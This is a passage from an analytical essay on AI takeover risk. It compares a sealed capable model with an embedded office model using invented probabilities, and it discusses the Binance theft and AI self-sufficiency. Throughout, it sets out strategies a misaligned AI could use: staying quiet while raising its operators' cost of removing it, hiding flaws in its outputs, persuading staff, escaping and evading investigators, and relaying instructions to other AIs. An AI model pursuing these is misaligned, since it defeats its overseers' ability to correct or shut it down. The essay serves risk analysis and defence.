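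L may grow too, since a system that runs more of the economy can do more harm. If L and K rose at the same rate and q stayed the same, the operator would remain just as willing to remove the system. The operator eventually becomes unwilling if the cost of removal grows faster than the expected loss, and there is reason to think it often will. An operator sees the cost of removal in its own accounts every year, whereas most of the possible harm would fall on other people.

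People who have become unwilling to remove an AI system can become willing again. If strong evidence of misalignment arrived in year 8 and raised q to 10%, the expected loss would be $50 billion, about twice the cost of removal, and the operator would have good reason to act. With these numbers, the same evidence would come too late from about year 10 onward. In Kokotajlo's example, AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to restrain them. A frightening enough discovery could overcome that opposition, so it becomes a point of no return only if it lasts until people have lost the ability to act, or until no evidence they are likely to get would justify the cost.

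During those years, a system would only have to avoid giving anyone a reason to revise q. Helping with more of the organisation's work would raise K without looking like resistance.

Operators can keep K low by preparing. If keeping a system carried an expected loss of $5 billion and removing it cost $10 billion, an operator would leave it in place. If a tested alternative cut the removal cost to $1 billion, the operator would remove the system and be $4 billion better off, so it could sensibly spend up to that much on the alternative. A contract with a second supplier would not be enough, because most of the Pentagon's trouble came from workflows, approvals and habits. Staff would also need to build the important workflows on both models, get the second model certified in advance, and occasionally work for a week without the first.

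## Comparing an isolated capable system with an embedded weaker one

Suppose both systems from the opening example have the wrong aims and try to take control. The brilliant model runs on a sealed machine and has no copies elsewhere. The mediocre model does office work for thousands of organisations. Its developer runs it in a few data centres and can halt every copy. People would have to notice the problem, respond to it, cope with whatever the system did next, and repair the damage.

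### Discovery

The office model would probably be caught first, because it acts far more often and isn't good at hiding. Suppose it takes 10 million actions a day, one in 10,000 of them serves its own aims, and auditors check one action in 1,000 at random. They would check 10,000 actions a day and should find about one that serves the model's aims. The sealed model gives only 50 answers a day, and the staff read them all. If one answer in 10,000 is an attempt at manipulation, there is one about every 200 days. If the staff recognise one attempt in ten, they should expect to wait about five and a half years to catch one.

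This assumes that the auditors can tell deliberate misbehavior from honest mistakes. The office model makes many honest mistakes, so an auditor who finds a payment to the wrong account may report a bug and investigate no further. If that happened nearly every time, the office model could go undetected for longer than the sealed one. Better tools for reading a model's intentions from its internal workings would help auditors detect both models sooner.

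People also have to work out who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants play senior US officials facing a crisis. One scenario was a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. If an embedded system caused trouble at thousands of companies, it could look like the work of a hostile government. The sealed model is easier to investigate, unless it has acted through a person who has since left the room.

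### The first response

Any member of the sealed model's staff can cut the power. If there are five of them, and each has an independent 50% chance of acting on a warning sign, the chance that at least one acts is 97%. If company policy required all five to agree, the chance of a shutdown would be 3%. The staff may also want to wait, for instance because the model is halfway through designing a cancer drug.

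The office model's developer could halt it just as quickly, but that would also stop wages and deliveries. Fully replacing it would take months even with rival models available, as it did at the Pentagon. The developer would more likely start with a less disruptive measure, such as limiting payments, and leave the model running while people debated further steps. If customers had a tested alternative, they could switch the model off almost as readily as the sealed model's staff could switch off theirs.

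### The counter-move

The sealed model has few options, but it could use them very well. It could try to win over a staff member, or it could hide something in its work, such as a flaw in a program that thousands of companies will later install. The hidden flaw could get out without anyone breaking a rule, because people built the model to use its answers outside the sealed environment. The staff could mostly prevent this by releasing only answers they can fully check, but that would make the model much less useful.

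The office model's best move is probably to keep working. Threatening to stop paying wages would unite its customers against it, whereas their own managers will argue for keeping it if it stays quiet. A mediocre planner might not see this, and might make a clumsy attempt to copy itself that convinces the customers to remove it. The result would be different if a person or a more capable AI gave it a good plan.

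### Recovery

If the staff cut power to the isolated model in time, they have almost nothing to repair. If it has already escaped, people may never get rid of it, because it can look for new computers, money and helpers as fast as they take away the old ones. With the office model, people know where it runs and what it does, and it isn't clever enough to stay ahead of them for long. Removing it might mean a year of late wages and lost records, but they would probably succeed as long as someone still knew how to do its work.

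A simple formula combines the stages:

P(irreversible) = P(people don't stop it in time) × P(they can't recover afterwards)

The percentages below are invented, and each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Sealed model | Office model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% × 80% = 4% | 50% × 6% = 3% |
| The sealed model's staff are easy to persuade | 20% × 80% = 16% | 3% |
| The staff release only answers they can fully check | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 3% |
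| The office model's customers have a tested alternative | 4% | 10% × 6% = 0.6% |
| Nobody remembers how to do the office model's work | 4% | 50% × 40% = 20% |

The starting totals are close only because of the numbers chosen, and modest changes put either system well ahead. In the most likely case, the office model is much harder to reverse, because stopping it takes months and stopping the sealed model takes a second. In the worst case, the sealed model is harder to reverse, because it escapes and is capable enough to keep resisting, which the office model is too weak to do.

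### The argument that capability matters more

People can close a system's accounts and freeze its money, but it keeps the skill it used to get them. Suppose an escaped system opens a new account every two days, and investigators need ten days to find and close each one. It will have about five accounts open at any time, however many they have closed. If the investigators work twice as fast, it will still have two or three. The office model can't open new accounts, so it will have none once people close its existing ones.

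A very capable system might also find moves that defenders haven't thought of and so can't block. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* contrasts confining an AI at its source with a more optimistic proposal from RAND to protect critical infrastructure well enough to withstand attacks by a superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect people from criminals, rogue states or companies that used such a system, and even from models that anyone can download. But it would require defenders to guard every target that matters, including those they haven't recognised as targets, whereas confinement only requires them to secure the place where the AI is kept.

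The weakness in this argument is that a system keeps its skills only while a copy of it exists, and a stored copy is part of its position. The sealed model's staff can delete its only copy. Capability therefore outlasts the loss of accounts and money only if the system has a copy that is safe from deletion, which the sealed model doesn't have until it escapes. A system also needs some channel through which to make surprising moves. A model that can only answer yes or no to its staff's questions has far fewer ways to surprise them than one that writes software.

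### The argument that position matters more

An embedded system can be hard to remove even if it never resists and has no plan, because removing it would hurt its customers. That obstacle already exists, whereas an ingenious escape from isolation is still hypothetical. People also know how to contain dangerous things, as they do in high-security laboratories, and a model's capability hardly matters if they can keep it isolated.

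Cold Takes argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity, which is a good reason not to rely on AIs' intelligence being limited. But the argument assumes human-level ability and coordination, and the office model has neither. Thousands of organisations would suffer if the model stopped working, but it couldn't get them to act together.

Being hard to remove also protects the office model only until strong evidence against it makes removal worth the trouble, unless its customers can no longer manage without it by then.

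Isolation has to hold every day, at every company that has such a model. If ten companies each have a 3% chance of a lapse in any year, the chance of at least one lapse in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. OpenAI's research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, so lapses do happen at leading companies. That one ended in a pause rather than a takeover, and a lapse may give a model very little. Still, people have commercial reasons to loosen the isolation of a useful model, whereas laboratories that store dangerous viruses rarely face such pressure from customers.

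### A stronger model in the same job

The office model might not stay mediocre. When its developer releases a better model, the new one can inherit the old one's accounts, permissions and customers overnight, without anyone granting new access. In the invented contest described earlier, doubling the embedded system's capability while keeping its resources the same raises its chance of winning from 14% to 39%.

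In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR expects AI companies to adopt more capable systems quickly, because they will already have automated much of their work with earlier ones. An upgrade from the same supplier is also easier than the Pentagon's change of suppliers, because the contract, the connections and most of the staff's habits can stay the same.

The upgraded system would combine the isolated system's capability with the embedded system's position, the most dangerous feature of each. Auditors who had learned to spot a clumsy model's misbehaviour would be watching a skilful one, and its better work would give them less reason to watch. Switching it off would be as disruptive as before. It would also keep the old model's authority over payments, which people may have granted because that model obviously couldn't have planned a fraud.

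An upgrade can also reduce the risk, because it replaces the old model's aims along with its skills. If the office model is misaligned and its successor isn't, the update removes the dangerous system without interrupting anyone's wages. Keeping a trustworthy old version available also gives the customer a fallback if the new one misbehaves.

A cautious company could cancel a model's permissions at every upgrade and restore them in stages, starting with read-only access. But if a new model arrived every two months and each review took three weeks, the system would spend about a third of its time under restrictions. The company might therefore reasonably limit full reviews to large improvements and to roles that involve money, security or other people's permissions.

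### The theft from Binance

A capable outsider doesn't need to wait for an upgrade if it can use the access of a system already in place. Human attackers did something like this to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes a campaign that began in June, when an engineer on the company's wallet team downloaded a developer tool containing malware. Binance detected it, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

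In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fake company put him through several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then gave him a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five online wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. They then moved on to bitcoin and others.

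The thieves took $6.34 billion, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post) that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The other steps relied on familiar tricks such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and he said "none of it required a model".

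The AI tool seems to have had no aims of its own in the theft; people with better plans used its access. The attackers also had a compromised laptop, so the theft doesn't show how far they would have got with the tool alone, or whether they could have managed without it. But the theft does show that an auditor who asks only what an embedded system might try to do will miss what others could do through it.

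The outsider could be an AI, such as the sealed model. Suppose it writes a report, and a member of staff sends the report to a company that uses the office model. If the office model treats a sentence in the report as an instruction about a payment, the sealed model has influenced that payment without an account or a network connection. Staff would therefore need to check the sealed model's answers for their effect on other AI systems as well as on people. However, nobody has shown that an AI could carry out a campaign like the one against Binance from inside a sealed room, and the office model's developer could make such instructions harder to pass on.

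The theft also offers some evidence about regaining lost position. Binance revoked the attackers' access in June, but they kept what they had learned and were in again by September. This only partly supports the argument for capability. The company says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, and attackers can fail that often only if they have staff, money and a safe place to work from. The sealed model has none of these, so it might not get a second attempt if its first one failed.

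Greig reports that Binance lost valuable time because it had to work out, during the attack, how to revoke access and authorisations. Many companies would be slow for the same reason. Binance also temporarily suspended all deposits and withdrawals, according to its *Security Incident Update*, so its effort to stop the thieves disrupted its customers too. By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the thieves took. Meanwhile, the thieves were moving the rest to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

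Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to the job hunt. He recommends promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The same promise would make sense for the people around a sealed model. Without it, someone who has done the model a small improper favour might hide it and then be easier to pressure into a larger one.

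### Who keeps the power on?

Both systems would need people to run the power stations, repair the cooling and make new chips. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone at which this dependence would end, when an AI population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

The AIs would first have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply and the machines they run on. They could make room for some extra copies by running more efficiently, but to keep growing they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. Cotra stresses that capability alone isn't enough. AIs might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people had never given them robots, they might not be able to build any before the electricity failed. Self-sufficiency therefore also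 depends on position.

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years. They disagree mostly about robots. Lee doubts that machines will soon match human hands, or work for years without expensive repairs. Six years earlier he had written about sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still hadn't. Cotra thinks that robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and that AI research is improving the brains quickly.

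They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems in this kind of skill, and that more capable systems could work it out by trial and error. If she is right, this training would make the AIs less dependent on people. If a factory's experts retired as its AI systems learned the work, people would also come to rely more on the AIs and be less able to recover.

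For now, dependence on human labour limits how irreversible any AI takeover could be, but losing some kinds of labour would affect an AI much sooner than losing others. Without electricity, a data centre stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, whereas a shortage of new chips would take years to matter. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year without being replaced, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. People trying to stop an AI by withdrawing their labour would therefore do better to start with its power supply, provided they could locate it.

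Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like researchers to measure this number and track how it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep an AI running after a takeover.

### Keeping people at work

AI systems may not need to be self-sufficient to have control. Cotra accepts that they might take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, but that it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't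 put up with it.

An AI might not need earpieces, because a power station's staff already keep data centres running for their wages. Most of them wouldn't know that an escaped AI was one of the customers, and they couldn't cut it off by going on strike without also cutting off hospitals and homes. The office model is better placed here than the sealed one because it already handles the payroll. But it would need help to control people through payroll, since they can pay one another in other ways once they realise what is happening.

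People would keep some power while their work was needed, as Emerson's account of dependence implies, and they would lose it gradually. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any industry. At adequacy, AIs can just about produce something without people. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes an AI play worse.

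In the industries that produce AI, AI becomes self-sufficient at roughly the adequacy threshold. An AI at that threshold could survive without people, but its output would collapse, so it would still have a strong reason to keep them working and perhaps to bargain with them. Once it reached supremacy, it would no longer have that reason, and Cotra thinks a takeover would then be trivial for AI systems that wanted one. She expects a period in between when nobody will be sure how replaceable the remaining workers are, so people might keep relying on their power to strike after they had lost most of it.

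### Control and damage

To take over permanently, an AI has to keep control after seizing it. If it has a 95% chance of keeping control through each month, its chance of still being in control after five years is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. A real system might become more secure with time, but it would have to get through the early months first. Even a brief loss of control can do permanent harm, because regaining control doesn't bring back the dead. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in Science, accordingly lists irreversible loss of control separately from large-scale social harms and malicious uses.

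Extinction is the hardest kind of damage for an AI to cause. In an article for Scientific American, RAND researchers conclude that an AI would need four things to cause it: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. An AI that caused extinction by accident wouldn't need the objective, but it would still have to do enormous harm.

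*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, at any pace. It argues that taking control by force can require very few deaths, citing the Dutch surrender to Germany in 1940 after about 1,150 deaths in a country of 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. The paper is right that conquest is much easier than extermination. But the German army had the troops to occupy the country, and the occupation ended five years later because other countries defeated Germany. An AI would need an equivalent to those troops, and its control would be irreversible only if nobody outside that control was strong enough to defeat it.

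Damage short of extinction requires much less. The thieves who robbed Binance never controlled the company and didn't need to stay in its systems for long. The office model could cause lasting harm through a simple fault, such as wiping medical records that nobody had backed up. The sealed model could cause lasting harm with one answer that helped somebody make a weapon.

An AI's dependence on people also protects less against damage than against lasting control. An AI that doesn't care about surviving, or that is following orders from someone who wants to cause harm, has no reason to spare the power stations it runs on.
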